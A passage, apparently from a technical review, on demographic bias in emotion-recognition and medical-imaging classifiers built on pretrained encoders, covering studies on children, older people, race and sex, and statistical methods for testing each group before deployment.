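| EmoNet | 66% | 88% |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 48% | 86% |
| DDAMFN++ | 64% | 84% |
| LibreFace | 59% | 75% |

The features clearly contain much information about children's expressions that the original heads did not use. OpenFace 3.0 had the least accurate original head, yet one of the better new heads was trained on its features. Four of the new heads also scored far above the 66% that untrained adults average on CAFE, but unlike those adults, the heads had been trained on labelled photographs of 108 children.

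The comparison gives less clear evidence about age. The new head was trained on child data and the original was not, but that training also exposed it to CAFE's lighting, cameras and style of posing. Retraining on any unfamiliar collection, including one of adults, would probably have produced some of the improvement. The study has no adult photographs taken under the same conditions, so it cannot show how much of the misfit is due to the subjects' age.

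Other results suggest that it matters a great deal which collection the faces come from. On 80 studio portraits of children from the Radboud Faces Database, four of the five original heads scored between 89% and 96%. For EmoNet's valence predictions, the researchers did have a second set of adults, and the model did no worse on children than on these adults from an unfamiliar source. Its concordance correlation coefficient was 0.68 on AffectNet, 0.22 on videos of children and 0.21 on videos of the other adults.

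#### Open mouths and surprise

The original heads correctly classified 46% of CAFE's open-mouthed faces and 69% of its closed-mouthed ones. The two sets contain different mixes of expressions, but a gap of 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers corrected for this. The models labeled 65% of the misclassified open-mouthed faces as "surprise".

The jaw seems to be the main cue for surprise. Hallmen and colleagues used LibreFace to estimate how far each child's jaw had dropped. In the third of photographs with the smallest drop, an average of 7% of the models predicted surprise. This rose to 21% in the middle third and 51% in the top third. OpenFace's estimates of jaw drop had almost the same correlation with predictions of surprise. A classification head trained mainly on adults may have learned that a dropped jaw means surprise, which would also explain why the models labelled 56% of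 fearful children as surprised.

The study did not compare adults with open and closed mouths, so it is unclear how specific this problem is to children. Georgiou and colleagues note that fear and surprise look very similar on faces in general.

The original heads correctly classified 61% of the photographs of White children, 60% of those of Black children and 53% of those of South Asian children. The small difference between White and Black children makes skin tone an unlikely explanation for the lower South Asian score. Hallmen and colleagues hypothesize that the adult training data contained too few South Asian faces. CAFE includes only ten South Asian children, so two or three with unusual expressions could account for much of the gap. The p-value of 0.02 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers singled out the lowest-scoring of several groups.

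#### The refitted head

To test whether a developer could repair the classifiers without making them worse for adults, the researchers trained two new heads for each model in the same way. One was trained only on photographs of adults from AffectNet. The other was also trained on photographs from all four child collections, each weighted ten times as heavily as an adult photograph.

| Test set | Adults only | Adults and children |
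|---|---|---|
| CAFE (ages 2–8) | 58–66% | 81–87% |
| NIMH-ChEFS (ages 10–17) | 56–75% | 78–91% |
| AffectNet (adults) | 57–68% | 56–68% |

This comparison is fairer than the one with the original heads because only the child data differed. No model lost more than 1.5 percentage points on adults. On CAFE, most of the improvement came from the first 10 to 25 children, with about eight photographs each. EmotiEffLib's accuracy on open-mouthed faces rose from 49% to 85%, and the share it misclassified as surprised fell from 38% to 7%.

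The improvement mostly did not carry over to children in other datasets. When the researchers trained heads on three of the four child datasets and tested them on the fourth, DDAMFN++ and OpenFace improved by only four or five points on average. EmotiEffLib hardly changed, and EmoNet and LibreFace got worse, with LibreFace losing 18 points on NIMH-ChEFS.

The embeddings of each expression had shifted in a different direction in each collection, which suggests that the original heads' errors did not come mainly from a general difficulty with children's faces. If they had, training on any children should have helped. Age could still be part of the reason for the different shifts, since a toddler's face differs from a teenager's, but so could cameras, instructions and labelling. A developer of a classroom tool would therefore need examples of similar children filmed in similar classrooms, and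 even those might not be enough for spontaneous behaviour. On one set of videos of children's natural reactions, the five original models scored 30–42%, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34%.

### Older faces

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, focused on older people. They fine-tuned three image networks pretrained on ImageNet on 257,168 AffectNet photographs, then tested them on posed portraits of children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over. AffectNet doesn't record age, so the researchers estimated it with software that is typically off by about five years.

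All three networks often labelled neutral older faces sad or angry, and they confused older people's sadness with disgust. The researchers suspect that the networks mistake wrinkles and folds for the creases an expression makes in a younger face. The networks recognised fear better as age rose, however, because they confused it less with surprise. This fits the errors that Hallmen and colleagues found in young children.

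The researchers then retrained the networks with more weight on rare combinations of age and expression. If $N_{s,a}$ is the number of training photographs with expression $s$ and age group $a$, each photograph gets the weight

$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest combination. The table shows the average F1 for two of the networks.

| Network and training | Children | Adults | Aged 60+ |
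|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ConvNeXt, age-weighted | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| MobileNetV3, ordinary | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV3, age-weighted | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

For ConvNeXt, the gap between adults and older people fell from 0.092 to 0.038, almost entirely because older people's results improved. MobileNetV3's gap shrank by a similar amount, but nearly half of that reduction came from worse results for adults. Since the photographs stayed the same and only their weights changed, underrepresentation in AffectNet probably caused much of the original gap.

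The researchers trained the whole network each time, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap comes from deficient features or a poorly fitted classification head. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The older faces all came from one dataset, FACES, with 114 photographs per expression and none of surprise, while the adult faces came from five datasets. Some of the difference between the age groups may therefore come from differences between FACES and the other datasets.

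### Race and posed expressions

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined both a classifier's training data and its output. They sampled 381 photographs from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, another popular collection of faces from the web. Both datasets are meant to show natural expressions, but they judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed, using clues such as a smile without raised cheeks, a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or someone facing the camera under artificial light. These clues are indirect, and the samples contained equal numbers of each emotion, so the shares in the full datasets could be quite different.

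Only about 4% of the people in the samples had the darkest skin tones, too few to check whether the datasets' own labels were biased against them.

Khan and Stinson then took one classifier trained on each dataset and ran it on FairFace, a collection of faces with balanced race labels. They sampled the faces that the classifiers labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and checked how many were actually smiling or neutral.

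| Perceived race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% |

The researchers' reasoning that an unbiased classifier would produce the same percentages for every group holds only if the groups smile equally often in FairFace. Suppose a classifier gives a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 80% of unhappy ones, whatever the person's race. If 80% of one group are smiling and the rest are unhappy, a third of its negative labels will go to smiling faces, which matches the figure for Black faces. If 70% of another group are smiling, the share will be 23%, which matches the figure for White faces.

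However, different rates of smiling are unlikely to explain the whole result. Adding the two columns shows that 16% of the Black faces with negative labels, and 44% of the White ones, were neither smiling nor neutral. For equal error rates to produce that difference, the ratio of smiling and neutral faces to other faces in FairFace would have to be about four times as high for Black people as for White people. The classifiers probably misread Black faces as negative more often, but counting how many smiling faces of each race get a negative label would be a better test.

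This finding is consistent with the similar accuracy for Black and White children in CAFE, because a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of errors on each. Khan and Stinson tested finished classifiers, so their results do not show whether the encoder, the head or the labels caused the difference.

### Ranking and thresholds in chest X-rays

Medical images provide better evidence about encoders, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of scans with patients' age, sex and sometimes race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones et al., 2023) tested a pretrained chest X-ray encoder on 127,118 scans. Compared with their average across all groups, classifiers built on the encoder performed 6.8–7.8% worse at identifying women's scans with no abnormality and 10.7–11.6% worse at detecting fluid around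 the lungs in Black patients.

Later work examined whether gaps like these come from the features or the classification head. A medical classifier usually gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. The AUC depends only on how these scores rank the scans, so a group can have a normal AUC and still have more errors. In this invented example, the scores of scans with and without the disease each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 1.5 higher for scans with the disease. Every score in group B is 0.4 higher than it would be in group A.

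| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Scans with the disease flagged | 80% | 89% |
| Scans without the disease flagged | 26% | 40% |

The encoder works equally well for both groups here. In the linear head $Wz + b$, the weights $W$ are right for both groups and only the constant $b$ fits group B badly, which is the mildest kind of misfit.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern using nine frozen encoders, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and RAD-DINO, a version of DINOv2 trained on chest X-rays. They trained a linear head on each encoder for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia, making 117 classifiers. Each classifier used the same threshold for all patients. Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race. The table shows how many of the classifiers had a significant difference between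 racial groups.

| Measure | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median false-positive gap | 12 points | 6 points |

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed diseases, as expected if scores are shifted between groups. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the typical classifier wrongly flagged 13% of healthy scans from Hispanic patients and 28% from White patients. It detected 50% of the diseases in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, so neither group was clearly better served.

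Pretraining does not seem to be the source of these shifts. The researchers pretrained 22 more encoders on chest X-rays, some of them on equal numbers of scans from each racial category. The median false-positive gap was 9.6 points with balanced data, 8.9 with the hospital's natural mix, and 9.3 for an encoder with random weights and no pretraining. The cause is more likely to be the scans themselves, the labels, or which patients go to each hospital. For example, if "healthy" scans from one group more often show some other illness, those scans could get higher scores for that reason.

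The study is weaker evidence that the features are equally good for every race. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.060, but only gaps above about 0.08 would have been significant, even before correction for multiple tests. A moderate deficit in the features could therefore have gone unnoticed. For age, 64 of the 117 classifiers ranked scans significantly less accurately for some groups than for others within the same hospital, which a new threshold would not fix.

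Pooling patients from two hospitals can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist at either hospital. When the researchers pooled all the patients, 40 classifiers showed a significant racial difference in AUC. Most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert and all of the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR, so comparing racial groups partly meant comparing hospitals.

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant AUC differences by skin type in skin photographs, or by race in eye scans. The groups in these datasets were smaller, and the tests would usually have missed an AUC gap below about 0.07.

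### Whether a better encoder narrows the gap

Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a 2024 study led by Anurag Vaidya that compared cancer classifiers across demographic groups. Stronger encoders, pretrained on large numbers of unlabeled tissue images, narrowed the differences between groups but did not remove them. They did better than weaker encoders even when the weaker ones were combined with methods designed to reduce bias.

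There are similar hints in work on eye disease. *OphMAE* (2026) presents a new encoder for eye scans. In several tasks, its false-positive rates were more even across groups than those of the established encoder RETFound, though gaps between age groups remained. RETFound was trained on 904,170 retinal photographs, 90% of them from a single London hospital's dataset (*Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, 2024).

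Some reports of improvement are harder to interpret. *GlaucomaMarker* (2026) uses an "equity-scaled" AUC, which is the ordinary AUC lowered when performance differs between groups. Across age groups, its two models scored 0.65 and 0.72, while an earlier model, FLAIR, scored 0.62. A model can raise this score by becoming more accurate for everyone, so a higher value does not establish that the gap shrank. The study left out Hispanic and mixed-race patients because it had only four and eight images of them, respectively.

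A more accurate encoder can narrow the gap between some groups and widen it between others. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, chest X-ray classifiers built on RAD-DINO were more accurate than those built on BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on captioned medical images. The study measured underdiagnosis, the share of scans with disease that a classifier labels healthy. This rate was higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, by 13.6 percentage points with RAD-DINO and 16.7 with BiomedCLIP. But the gap between Black and White patients was slightly larger with RAD-DINO (10.6 points against 9.5).

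A small gap between groups can also be a sign of a poor encoder. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), DINOv2 was the only encoder without significant gaps, but it had the lowest median score of the encoders tested.

Using a more powerful head on the same encoder can also have unpredictable effects on the gaps between groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using a frozen RAD-DINO encoder. The simplest put a linear head on its final output. The most complex added a component with 38 million weights that could use features from any part of the image at four of the encoder's layers. This method was the most accurate for all eight findings, and raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86. It narrowed some gaps between groups, such as the racial gap for lung lesions,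 but introduced others, including consistently larger racial differences for pneumonia.

The choice of encoder can still affect gaps between groups after full fine-tuning. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found F1 gaps between men and women of 2.5 points with the GLoRIA model and 12.6 points with a version of MedCLIP. F1 depends on the classification threshold, so it's unclear from these gaps which model had the more unequal features.

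### How a scan can reveal race or sex

Encoders can identify patients' demographic groups from medical images when doctors cannot. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), a linear probe on a frozen chest X-ray encoder recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and predicted demographic attributes better than three radiologists. A senior researcher quoted by Harvard Medical School called the same task on pathology slides a "mission impossible" for human pathologists.

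A visible cue is unnecessary because many faint ones can add up. Suppose a feature differs between two groups by only a tenth of a standard deviation. On its own it gives an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. If $k$ independent features each differ by $d$ standard deviations, the best linear combination differs by

$$d\sqrt{k}$$

With 100 such features, the difference is one standard deviation and the AUC is 0.76. Embeddings often contain several hundred numbers, and a linear probe can find the right combination even though no single number would mean anything to a doctor.

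The largest search for such signals, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), used 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients in New York. The researchers fed frozen embeddings of small patches from each slide into classifiers for 25 organs. The average AUC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The classifiers predicted sex almost perfectly from stomach tissue (0.97) but poorly from pancreas tissue (0.59).

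Some of the signal may be biological, since breast tissue changes with age and skin varies in pigment. Some may come from medical practice, if doctors take biopsies from different groups for different reasons. Disease is also a clue to a patient's group. People aged 20 to 34 supplied 30% of the breast samples with fibroadenoma, a benign lump, but only 10% of all breast samples. Yet when Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the average AUC fell by no more than about 0.02. Differences in staining and scanning can also reveal a patient's group when groups attend different hospitals, though this health system does both centrally.

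As with gender in speech encoders, these findings do not show that a classifier uses the information. RAD-DINO's embeddings reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, but in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* the underdiagnosis gap between men and women was close to zero. Gupta and colleagues found that RAD-DINO's early layers held the least information about race, yet classifiers built on those layers had some of the largest gaps between groups.

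As with CLIP's attention heads, a better test is to compare results with and without the suspected cue. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models on patients with a collapsed lung. All six did worse on scans that showed no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The models seem to have relied partly on the drain to detect the disease, and that cue is least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

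*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* took a similar approach to demographic information, mathematically removing whatever a linear probe could read about age, race and sex from the embeddings. When new heads were trained on the altered embeddings, the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The original heads had therefore probably used age, or something closely tied to it, in a way that harmed younger patients. The evidence on race is too weak to support the same conclusion. The gap between Black and White patients halved with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval included no change, and the gap barely changed with RAD-DINO.

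Removing information about a patient's group can also remove useful medical information, since many diseases become more common with age. The AUC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 or over had slightly less underdiagnosis than the largest age group before the removal and slightly more after it. The pattern of gaps also depended on the hospital. On a second collection of chest X-rays, from the US National Institutes of Health, the gaps before removal were small, and patients aged 60 to 80 had less underdiagnosis than those aged 40 to 60.

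## Why and how to test each group before deployment

Chest X-ray classifiers built on the same encoders had large gaps between groups in one collection of scans and small ones in another, so neither set of results would have been a safe guide to the other. This is one reason for per-group evaluation, which means reporting a classifier's results for each group as well as overall. The full argument for it has four premises:

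1. A classifier can inherit a bias from its encoder.
2. Bias scores measured on the encoder do not reliably reveal whether this has happened.
3. Overall accuracy can look good while one group gets much worse results.
4. The people in that group bear the cost of the extra errors.

If these claims are true, whoever deploys a classifier should first measure its errors on each group it will serve, using the product's own task and setting.

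The celebrity-face experiment shows that a classifier can inherit bias from a pretrained encoder. The evidence from speech is weaker, since Lin and colleagues found gaps of similar size on some datasets without any pretrained encoder. But each group is still worth testing when the encoder is not the source of bias. Testing the finished classifier reveals a gap whether it comes from the encoder, the labelled clips or the decision threshold. Examining the encoder can reveal only the first of these sources, and it may miss even that, because encoder scores were not reliably linked to classifier bias in the retest on six emotion datasets.

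The company sees an average over thousands of calls, which can hide the harm to a caller whom the tool wrongly marks as angry. That caller usually never learns what the tool decided and so is unlikely to complain. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is fair.

### Balanced data and vendors' audits

Balancing the training data often helps, but it doesn't replace testing each group. Salman and colleagues' classifiers still depended on gender after training on equal numbers of young men, young women, old men and old women. In Herron and colleagues' work on phonemes, the probe made more errors on some groups whichever speakers it learned from. Balancing also covers only the attributes that developers count, so a dataset with equal numbers of women and men may still include hardly anyone over 65.

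A vendor's audit can help a company choose between finished tools and decide which groups to examine closely. audEERING, for instance, publishes differences in recall and precision by gender. But an audit's results may not hold for the buyer's callers, because the vendor tested the tool on its own recordings at its own settings, and the callers may have different accents, phone lines and reasons for calling.

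The gap between groups also depends on the alarm threshold. In the invented X-ray example, where group B's scores were 0.4 too high, the tool wrongly flagged 26% of group A's healthy scans and 40% of group B's. If a hospital raised the threshold until the tool flagged only 5% of group A's healthy scans, it would still flag about 11% of group B's. The gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to six, but group B's rate would be about double group A's instead of one and a half times as high. The vendor's figures would therefore be wrong for this hospital even if its patients were identical to the vendor's.

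### What an overall score hides

Suppose a company tests its tool on 1,000 clips, each from a different caller.

| Group | Clips | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| B | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |

The overall accuracy of 88% is close to group A's result and doesn't show how the tool performs on group B. Raising group B's accuracy to 90% would add only two points to the overall figure, and a tool that misclassified all of group B's clips would still score 81%. Overall accuracy can also rise when an update makes the tool worse for group B. If an update raised group A's accuracy to 91% and lowered group B's to 62%, overall accuracy would rise to 88.1%, and a developer who checked only that figure would adopt the update.

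Small groups bring a different problem, because their results are imprecise. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ clips, a good 95% confidence interval is Wilson's:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The table gives the interval when a tool is right about 70% of a group's clips.

| Clips from the group | 95% interval |
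|---|---|
| 20 | 48–85% |
| 50 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 60–78% |
| 400 | 65–74% |
| 1,000 | 67–73% |

In the example, the interval for group A is 88–92%, and the gap between the groups is between 11 and 29 points, which is imprecise but clearly not zero. If the 70% for group B came from only 20 clips, the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 40 points. A perfect score on a small group is not very reassuring either, because a tool that makes no errors on $n$ clips could still have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 clips.

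#### Several clips from one person

These intervals assume that every clip comes from a different person. When each person supplies $m$ clips, and results for clips from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the clips hold as much information as a smaller number from separate people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the classifier's accuracy on individual callers averages 70% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, $\rho$ is about 0.11. Then 100 clips from ten callers give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 51 clips from 51 callers, and 100 clips from two callers give about as precise an estimate as 16 clips from 16 callers.

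The usual remedy is to resample by person. The developer draws people at random from the group, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps all the clips of each person drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual clips would ignore the correlation between clips of the same person and make the interval too narrow. With very few people, resampling by person also makes the interval too narrow, by nearly a fifth for ten people.

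### Why the worst gap looks too big

Audits often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. This number is too large on average, because the group with the highest score is partly the luckiest and the one with the lowest partly the unluckiest. If $k$ groups of $n$ people all have the same true accuracy $p$, the expected gap is about

$$d_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $d_k$ is the average range of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For eight groups, $d_k$ is 2.85. With 50 people in each and a true accuracy of 80% for everybody, the square root is 0.057, so the expected gap is 16 points, all of it noise.

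| People per group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | 12 points | 16 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 6 points | 8 points | 10 points |
| 800 | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |

A company that checks 16 groups will tend to report a larger gap between groups than one that checks two, even if their tools are equally fair. A regulator or buyer who ranks products by this gap would penalise the more thorough company.

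To test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, a developer can shuffle the group labels among the people, recalculate the gap between the best and worst groups, and repeat several thousand times. With eight groups of 50 people, about one shuffle in 20 would give a gap of more than 24 points, so an observed gap of 20 would be weak evidence of unfairness. Resampling by person is unsuitable for measuring this gap because it adds to the noise already in the data, which widens the gap further.

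Comparing many groups makes it harder to tell which differences are real. In their audit of facial emotion classifiers, Khan and Stinson compared six groups with White people, using 361 to 401 faces per group. Among faces that the classifiers had labeled with a negative emotion, the share that were smiling differed significantly from the share for White people in four groups, and the share with a neutral expression differed in all six. These results use the ordinary 5% threshold, a chi-square value of 3.84. Correcting for six comparisons raises the threshold to 6.96. All four smiling results still exceed it, but the neutral result for Southeast Asian faces (6.14) does not. Correcting for all 12 tests raises the threshold to 8.21, and two more results narrowly miss it, including the difference in smiling between Black and White faces. The overall pattern remains under either correction, but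 because the borderline results depend on how many comparisons are counted, a developer should decide which comparisons to make before looking at the results.

#### Pooled estimates

A developer who needs a best guess for each group can pool information across them. The spread of the observed accuracies is partly real and partly noise, so subtracting the expected noise leaves an estimate of the real spread. If $s_g$ is the standard error for group $g$, $\bar a$ the average accuracy over the groups, and $\tau^2$ the estimated variance of the true accuracies, the pooled estimate is

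$$\tilde a_g = \bar a + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}\,(a_g - \bar a)$$

Suppose eight groups of 50 have an average observed accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 7 points across groups. The noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so $\tau^2$ is about 49 - 32 = 17, and the fraction is 17/49, or about 0.35. A group with an observed accuracy of 68% gets a pooled estimate of 76%.

Pooling gives more accurate estimates on average, but it can hide poor performance on a small group because it attributes much of that group's result to chance. A developer should publish the raw figure and its interval beside the pooled one. Pooling also makes little sense when there is already good reason to expect groups to differ. Children's speech, for example, is harder for several encoders, and pulling children's results toward the adult average would ignore this known difference.

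#### Planning the sample

The best remedy for noise is to recruit enough people. For a comparison of two groups with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a single comparison at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. Comparing every pair among eight groups takes 28 tests, and correcting for them raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.12.

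| True accuracies | People per group, one comparison | People per group, 28 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 118 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 393 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 1,369 |

These sample sizes include only people the measure applies to. To compare how often the tool detects anger in each group, a company needs 196 angry callers per group. If one caller in ten is angry, the company would need to label calls from nearly 2,000 callers per group.

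A random sample wastes much of this effort on the largest group. To get 196 people from a group that makes up 2% of callers, a company would have to sample about 9,800. Setting a quota for each group requires fewer people, and the company can then weight the results by the groups' real shares to calculate overall accuracy. Khan and Stinson also used quotas, sampling up to 50 faces for each combination of race and predicted emotion. This kept the groups similar in size, but the error rates can't be recovered directly when faces are selected by the classifier's prediction, so a quota should apply to people or to the raters' labels instead.

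### Combinations of attributes

Testing each attribute separately can miss a large disparity. In this invented case, if each combination of gender and age group has the same number of callers, the tool is equally accurate for women and men, and for younger and older people.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Men | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| All | 75% | 75% | 75% |

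Real patterns are usually less clear-cut, but a 2018 study that Khan and Stinson cite found that commercial gender-recognition software did particularly badly on darker-skinned women.

Testing every combination of attributes requires many callers. Two sexes, four age bands, six ethnic groups and two categories of native language make 96 combinations, so 1,000 callers would provide only about ten for each. One way to need fewer callers is to fit a statistical model in which every attribute has its own effect on the error. Ogunnubi and colleagues proposed their fairness score because, they argued, standard measures are applied to each attribute separately and so don't show how attributes act together. They checked the score on artificial data with planted biases. Across pairs of attribute and emotion, it had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure of how much each attribute affected the errors.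 The correlation for the difference in false-positive rates was almost as strong (-0.79), so the score's advantage over existing measures was slight.

An additive model, which gives each attribute a single weight, can be far off when a bias affects only people with a particular combination of attributes. In one of the planted biases, the error for anger was 0.9 for people who were both male and in the younger age group, and 0.1 for everyone else. With equal numbers in each combination, the best additive model predicts 0.7 for younger men, 0.3 for younger women and older men, and -0.1 for older women. It understates the harm to younger men and attributes some of it to people the bias did not affect. In the researchers' own check, the estimates were least accurate for people who had all four of the attributes linked to planted errors.

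A more reliable approach is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on who uses the product and where earlier studies found problems, and recruit enough people for each. The pooled model can then include an extra term for each remaining combination, which stays near zero unless the data support it. No method will detect every problem in a group of ten people.

### When groups call about different things

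The tool's overall accuracy can differ between groups even if it is equally accurate for both on each type of call. Suppose it classifies 90% of support calls and 70% of debt-collection calls correctly in both groups. If 80% of group A's calls and 30% of group B's are about support, and the rest are about debt collection, its overall accuracy is 86% for group A and 76% for group B.

To separate the two explanations, a developer can calculate each group's accuracy on each type of call, then average the types with the same weights $w_c$ for every group:

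$$a_g^{\text{std}} = \sum_c w_c\, a_{g,c}$$

With equal weights, both groups score 80% and the gap disappears. The unadjusted gap still matters because callers in group B get more wrong results. The adjusted figure helps identify what to fix, which here is the tool's performance on debt calls. Adjusting for too much can hide unfairness. If callers from one group sound more hesitant because the agent interrupts them, treating "hesitant calls" as a separate type would leave part of that unfairness out of the adjusted gap.

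Tests also need to account for recording conditions. When a group uses cheaper phones, its results reflect both voice and microphone. Scripted recordings on identical equipment remove the microphone difference, but they are less like the audio the product will handle in real use, so it is worth collecting both kinds.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

Most companies do not know their callers' ethnicity or native language. They can ask a sample of callers, but those who answer may differ from those who decline. They can also pay a panel of people to make test calls. Guessing callers' groups with another classifier is cheaper, but wrong guesses mix the groups and shrink the measured gap between them.

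The effect is strongest for minorities. In the earlier example, group A has 900 clips and group B has 100. If the software guessed the group correctly for 90% of the clips in each, it would assign 180 clips to group B, but half of those would really belong to group A.

| Guessed group | Clips from A | Clips from B | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 10 | 89.8% |
| B | 90 | 90 | 80.0% |

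Errors in guessed group labels can make a 20-point gap between groups look like a 10-point gap. If the classifier that guesses groups fails on the same people as the emotion classifier, which is plausible when both use the same encoder, the distortion could be larger, or it could make the gap look bigger than it is. Self-reported groups for a few hundred people are usually more useful than guesses for many thousands.

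### Equal precision or equal error rates

Some fairness goals conflict even when there is plenty of data. If a tool's scores are calibrated in every group, then three quarters of the clips it rates as 75% likely to be angry are angry in each group. For a tool that only flags or does not flag, the equivalent is equal precision, which means that the share of flagged callers who are angry is the same in each group. Both can conflict with equalized odds, which compares callers who have the same label.

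Let $\pi$ be the share of a group's clips that raters label angry. Then it follows from the definitions that

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{recall}$$

If two groups have the same precision and recall but a different $\pi$, their false-positive rates must differ. The only exception is a tool that makes no false alarms or catches no anger. Here are two groups of 100 clips each:

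| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 20 | 40 |
| Angry and flagged | 15 | 30 |
| Not angry but flagged | 5 | 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 6.3% | 16.7% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a caller who isn't angry is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged in group B. Lowering group B's false-positive rate to 6.3% without changing its recall would raise its precision to 89%, so a flag would then be more likely to be correct in group B than in the other group.

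The choice of measure should depend on what happens after a flag. If a flag brings an unwelcome supervisor into the call, the false-positive rate measures how often this happens to people who did nothing to deserve it. If a flag only decides which recordings a manager will listen to, equal precision across groups may matter more. A developer should choose the measure before seeing the results, because afterward it's easy to pick the one that makes the product look best.

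However, the formula takes $\pi$ from the labels, so Group B may seem to be angry twice as often only because raters are quicker to hear anger in its speakers' voices.

### Labels that share the bias

A classifier can match its labels perfectly and still be unfair. Suppose 20 of 100 callers in each group say they are angry. Raters label group A correctly, but in group B they also label 16 of the other 80 callers as angry.

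| Tool | Measured accuracy, A | Measured accuracy, B | Group B callers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 100% | 100% | 16 of 80 |
| Agrees with the callers | 100% | 84% | 0 of 80 |

When the tools are tested against the raters' labels, the one that copies the raters makes no errors and satisfies equalized odds, while the one that gets every caller right appears to have a 16-point gap between groups. Closing that gap would make the product less fair. More clips wouldn't help, because every additional label would have the same bias.

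Past research gives good reason to expect some bias of this kind. In a 1976 experiment by John and Sandra Condry, adults watched the same film of a baby reacting to a jack-in-the-box. Those who believed the baby was a boy were more likely to call the reaction anger, and those who believed it was a girl were more likely to call it fear. Khan and Stinson cite research finding that people in schools see Black children as angry more often than White children, and that people judge expressions more negatively on faces they regard as belonging to another race. These studies concern faces and whole bodies, so the size of the effect for voices on a telephone line is uncertain.

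Khan and Stinson partly avoided the problem by using a physical criterion. They counted a face as smiling if the corners of the lips were raised and the lips parted, and as neutral if they saw no muscle movement, without judging what the person felt. A negative label on a smiling face is then suspect whatever the original raters thought. They still had to judge each photograph by eye, but stereotypes are less likely to affect a judgment about whether lips are parted than one about whether someone looks hostile. They found a similar pattern when they grouped the faces by skin tone instead of race.

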